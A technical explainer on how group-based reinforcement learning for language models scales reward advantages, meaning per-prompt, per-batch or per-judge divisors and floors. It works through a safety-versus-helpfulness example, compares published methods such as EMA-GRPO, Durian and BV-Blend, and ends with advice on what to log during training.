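| Each prompt's own σ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
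| One constant, or one σ for the batch | 79% | 8% | 13% | 0.4% |
| One σ per judge | 47% | 5% | 47% | 1.4% |
| Own σ, but never less than 0.1 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 3% |
| Equal blend of own variance and judge's variance | 45% | 8% | 45% | 2% |

### One divisor for the whole batch

Dividing by a fixed constant or using batch scaling gives each group the same share as centring only, because every group is divided by the same number. Both methods weight prompts from the same judge evenly but do not equalize different judges. Either is therefore a reasonable choice when a single judge scores every prompt.

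Batch scaling makes a group's advantages depend on what else is in the batch. The four groups have a combined standard deviation of 1.02, so the answer with break-in instructions gets an advantage of −0.86. Without the wedding speeches, the combined standard deviation would be 0.22, and the same answer would get −3.9. Dividing by a fixed constant, such as the 0.1 in Plan-R1, avoids these swings, as well as the tiny shared divisor that Zihe Liu and colleagues blame for unstable training on easy problems. But with a constant, advantages shrink as scores converge, so any penalty for drifting from a reference model becomes relatively stronger.

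### One divisor per judge

Per-source scaling divides by a separate standard deviation for each judge or task. In the example, pooling the centred scores gives √[(2.0² + 0.2²)/2], or 1.42, for the two helpfulness groups and 0.234 for the two safety groups. Each judge then accounts for about half the total, and the violation still counts 33 times as much as the jitter, as it does with centring only.

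Per-source scaling removes differences in unit between judges and keeps differences in severity within each judge. If a safety judge deducts 100 points for one answer and 1 point for another on a different prompt, the first deduction still counts a hundred times as much. As with per-prompt scaling, developers have to set priorities after dividing the scores.

### OneThinker's running averages

Feng and colleagues used per-source scaling to train OneThinker, a model that answers questions about images and videos, locates objects and events, tracks objects and marks their outlines. They write that per-prompt scaling favours low-variance groups within each task, and that centring without scaling lets tasks with sparse, all-or-nothing scores, such as maths, dominate tasks whose scores vary over a small range, such as locating objects.

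Their method, EMA-GRPO, keeps two exponential moving averages (EMAs) for each task. One tracks the mean score and the other the mean squared score:

m₁ ← 0.99 m₁ + 0.01 × (mean of r in the current batch)

m₂ ← 0.99 m₂ + 0.01 × (mean of r² in the current batch)

σ_task = √(m₂ − m₁²)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ_task

Here μ is still the mean of the prompt's own group. The published formula for m₂ uses r instead of r², which is almost certainly a misprint. The two are equal when scores are 0 or 1, but OneThinker's segmentation score is the sum of three terms that can each reach 1. If the mean score were 2, the published formula would give a variance of 2 − 4 = −2, which is impossible.

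The method also has a less obvious feature. σ_task covers all the scores for a task, so it includes differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt:

variance of all scores = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

Subtracting μ removes the last term from the advantages but not from the divisor, so a task whose prompts differ widely in difficulty gets less weight. Suppose the wedding speeches average 3 points and the answers about Australia average 7. The helpfulness divisor then rises from 1.42 to 2.45. If the forged-prescription answers average 0.98, the safety divisor barely changes, and helpfulness's share of the total falls from 52 to 39 percent. Computing the divisor from the pooled centred scores, as in the table of shares, avoids this.

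Feng and colleagues compared the three methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight. All three methods started from the same supervised model, trained on worked examples. The table gives average benchmark scores, and higher is better.

| Task | Supervised training only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images and videos | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
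| Finding when an event happens | 31.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Finding where an object is | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Finding both when and where | 27.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Segmentation | 62.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO scored highest on all six tasks, beating the better of GRPO and Dr. GRPO by 1.0 to 5.2 points. GRPO beat Dr. GRPO on three tasks and lost to it on the other three. Segmentation was slightly worse after training with either of them than after supervised training.

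This is the best direct evidence for per-source scaling, but it only partly supports the explanation. If sparse scores dominated under centring only, Dr. GRPO should have fallen behind GRPO on tracking, where scores are graded, but it was 2.3 points ahead. The methods also produce advantages of different sizes but used the same coefficient for the penalty on drifting from the reference model. Some of EMA-GRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO could therefore come from stronger updates relative to that penalty. The results have no margins of error, which is understandable because training took about ten days on 32 processors.

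### Where per-source scaling goes wrong

Per-source scaling depends on correct source labels. If a developer mislabels the wedding-speech prompt as safety while the helpfulness model still scores it, the safety divisor rises from 0.234 to 1.17, and the violation's advantages shrink to a fifth of their proper size. A label can also be too broad. If "safety" covers both a yes-or-no checker and a grader that scores out of 100, the grader's scores determine nearly all of the shared divisor.

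A running average also lags behind the scores. With a decay of 0.99, an old value loses half its influence in 69 steps. If the spread of a judge's scores suddenly halves while their mean stays the same, the running σ is still about 1.7 times too large after 50 steps, so the judge has 60 percent of its intended weight. At the start of training, σ can instead be too small. If both averages begin at zero and the first scores are half 1s and half 0s, the first σ_task is 0.07 instead of 0.5, which makes the advantages seven times too large. Feng and colleagues limit advantages to between −5 and 5 while the averages settle.

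The most serious weakness for safety training is that a judge's divisor shrinks as the judge's scores vary less. Suppose a safety classifier gives violations 0 and safe answers nearly 1, with jitter of 0.01. When 2 percent of answers are violations, the pooled divisor is about 0.13, and a lone violation in a group of eight gets an advantage of −6.7. At 0.5 percent, the divisor is about 0.067 and the same violation gets −13. Under per-prompt scaling it gets −2.65 in both cases. A developer may welcome a strong penalty for rare violations, but a safe answer that the classifier mistakes for a violation gets the same penalty.

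If violations then stop, the divisor falls towards 0.01 and the jitter grows to full strength. A running average only delays this. With a decay of 0.99 and an initial violation rate of 0.5 percent, the jitter reaches half strength after about 270 steps. Per-source scaling solves the jitter problem only while the judge's scores still reflect real differences.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a related result for per-prompt scaling. The error in a prompt's estimated gradient has a lower bound proportional to τ²/σ², where τ² is the variance of the noise in the scores. If σ halves and the noise stays the same, the bound quadruples. Shrinking a shared divisor has the same effect on all of a judge's prompts at once.

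### Putting a floor under the divisor

A floor on σ limits this amplification directly. Dividing by σ or 0.1, whichever is larger, cuts the all-safe group's share from 25 to 3 percent in the example. It doesn't change groups of eight with right-or-wrong scores, because their σ is at least 0.331 whenever the scores differ. But all groups above the floor still get the same advantage size, so the near-identical answers about Australia still count as much as the wedding speeches.

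A single floor also makes the result depend on units again. If the safety classifier reported percentages, the jitter would have a σ of 1, well above the floor, and all four groups would again get 25 percent. Each judge needs its own floor, ideally based on how much its scores vary when it scores the same answer twice. Such a floor also works with per-source scaling, where it would keep the safety divisor from shrinking to the level of the jitter.

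*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to operate phone apps and scores each action from 0 to 1. It adds two artificial scores, 0 and 1, to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. With K real scores, σ is then at least 1/√(2(K + 2)), which is 0.224 when K = 8.

The artificial scores change the mean subtracted from each score as well as the divisor, so groups whose real scores are all equal now produce an update. If all eight actions score 0, the mean is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, and every action gets an advantage of −0.33. If all eight score 1, every action gets +0.33.

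A second component raises σ to a power that is above 1 for low-variance groups and below 1 for high-variance groups. Since σ is less than 1 here, an exponent above 1 makes the divisor smaller, which gives low-variance groups even more weight. Critics of dividing by σ already object to the extra weight these groups get.

Hu and colleagues tested both components on ordinary steps and on "trap" steps. In a trap step, something covers or alters the screen, or the instruction no longer matches what is on the screen, and the agent should go back or stop instead of guessing.

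| Method | Success on trap steps | Success on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.3% | 64.4% |
| Artificial scores only | 79.3% | 63.8% |
| Variable exponent only | 72.7% | 65.4% |
| Both | 80.2% | 65.6% |

The exponent alone lowered trap success by 5.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that it amplified noise in scores that were almost all 0 or 1. With the artificial scores in place, the same exponent did no harm. This supports using a floor whenever a method strengthens low-variance groups, although the full method gained only 1.9 points. Most of the agent's improvement on traps, from 13.9 to 71.2 percent, came from supervised training before reinforcement learning.

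A softer kind of floor blends the group's variance with a historical one. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, sort prompts into clusters with similar meanings and keep a running mean and variance for each cluster. The divisor is

s = √[w × (cluster's variance) + (1 − w) × σ²]

where w, between 0 and 1, is larger when the cluster's mean is known more precisely. The last row of the table of shares uses this formula with w = 0.5 and the judge's pooled variance in place of the cluster's. The all-safe group gets only 2 percent, because the judge's history keeps its divisor from collapsing. A precisely known mean doesn't guarantee that a prompt belongs in its cluster, however, so w can be high even when the history is misleading.

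With a 7-billion-parameter maths model, BV-Blend averaged 51.7 percent on maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5 percent for GRPO. The method also blends the group's mean with the cluster's mean, which gives silent groups an update. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the divisor.

### Pooling prompts of similar difficulty

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, argue that σ is unreliable because groups are small. Their method, Durian, shares a standard deviation among prompts of similar difficulty. It was designed for questions about images and measures difficulty in two ways. It sorts prompts into three pools by the visual complexity of the image. It also sorts them by the probability the model assigns to its own answers, using more pools, with good results at around 12.

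Durian centres each prompt's scores on their own group's mean and divides them by the standard deviation of all the scores in the pool. It then takes a weighted sum of three advantages, one from each kind of pool and one from ordinary GRPO, so it reduces the influence of per-prompt scaling but doesn't remove it.

Li, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 geometry problems and tested it on five benchmarks. Durian raised the average score from 56.9 to 59.2 percent when added to GRPO, and from 57.3 to 59.3 percent when added to DAPO. The reported improvement of 11.3 percent is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, which scored 53.3 percent. The main comparison doesn't include batch scaling or centring only, so it can't show whether sorting by difficulty helped or any shared divisor would have worked as well.

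One reason to doubt the sorting is that it can give hard prompts more weight than ordinary GRPO does. If the sorting worked perfectly, one pool might contain only prompts that the model solves 5 percent of the time. The pool's standard deviation would be √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218. A single right answer in a group of eight would then get an advantage of 0.875/0.218, or +4.0, compared with +2.65 in GRPO. On average, an improvement on these prompts would count 2.29 times as much as one on prompts with a 50 percent success rate. The arcsine objective gives the same ratio for large groups, while ordinary GRPO with groups of eight gives only 1.33.

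Durian is meant to reduce the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts, but sorting prompts perfectly by difficulty would increase it. Rough sorting mixes success rates within each pool, so the pools' divisors are more alike and the method behaves more like batch scaling. Durian may work partly because image complexity and the model's confidence are imperfect measures of difficulty. Pooling by difficulty doesn't equalize judges unless each judge has its own pools.

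### What developers have adopted

Several published training recipes no longer use per-prompt scaling. DeepSeek divided by the group standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1, but in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the advantage is just the score minus the group mean. *GDPO* attributes the change to concern about difficulty bias, but DeepSeek's description of the method gives no reason for it and no comparison with the scaled version. DeepSeek kept GRPO's length normalization, so it adopted only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes.

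DeepSeek-V3.2's training merged reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences into one stage. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model scored general requests against a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek says that merging the stages balanced performance across tasks. Without division by the standard deviation, the spreads of the scores set that balance, but DeepSeek doesn't report them.

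The Allen Institute for AI also chose to centre rewards without dividing by the standard deviation when training its open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) cites the difficulty bias described in the Dr. GRPO paper. Its judges for maths, code, instruction-following and chat all give scores from 0 to 1, but the spread of scores within that range can still differ between judges. The developers tested new algorithmic changes mainly on maths, where an imbalance between judges can't appear.

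Other developers use batch scaling, as Mistral did for *Magistral*. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model to compare batch scaling, per-prompt scaling and centring without scaling. All three performed similarly, and the researchers chose batch scaling as theoretically sound and marginally better. Their study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that such choices mainly affect how fast a model improves and have little effect on the level it eventually reaches.

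That result comes from automatically checked maths problems with 16 answers per prompt, so the largest σ was only about twice the smallest nonzero one. It is good evidence that the divisor matters little under those conditions, but weak evidence about its effect with a mixture of safety and helpfulness judges, where the spreads can differ by a factor of 200.

Two other methods keep the division in some form. Bay and Yearick point out that DAPO changes only which groups contribute to the update. *GDPO* adds batch scaling as a final step and reports that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

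### What to log during training

Developers can detect most of these problems from numbers the training program already computes, starting with σ for each source. Logging the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of σ would separate the two safety groups in the example, one of which contains a violation and the other only jitter. Their average of 0.17 hides that difference. If most of a judge's σ values fall below the variation in its scores when it grades the same answer twice, its scores probably no longer reflect real differences between answers.

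Developers should also log the share of silent groups by source, before any filtering. Suppose half the prompts go to a yes-or-no safety judge and the other half are graded for helpfulness. If 85 percent of the safety groups and none of the helpfulness groups are silent, safety supplies 13 percent of the total advantage size under per-prompt scaling, instead of half. Replacing silent groups, as DAPO and Olmo 3 do, would still leave only about 13 percent safety prompts in the batch if the replacements come from the same mixture of prompts. Developers who want to keep each source's share fixed should refill each source separately.

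With a graded judge, the share of groups with zero σ can be misleadingly low, because noise in the scores keeps σ above zero. Counting groups whose σ is below the judge's error gives a better figure. Hu and colleagues tracked a similar quantity, the fraction of advantages between −0.01 and 0.01, and saw it rise from 14 to 48 percent during ordinary GRPO training. That measure catches groups with equal scores but misses groups whose scores differ only by noise, because per-prompt scaling enlarges those differences into normal-sized advantages.

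The third number is each source's share of the total advantage size, which shows how the chosen divisor balances the sources. It is most useful when split by σ, because a judge's total alone may not show how much of it is jitter. It also helps to log the largest advantage from each source, since a sudden rise can mean that a shared divisor has become too small.

Equal advantages can produce unequal gradients, so a developer can compute a separate gradient for each source every few hundred steps and compare their lengths. This takes extra computation, but it also shows whether the safety and helpfulness gradients point in opposite directions, a conflict that no choice of divisor can fix.
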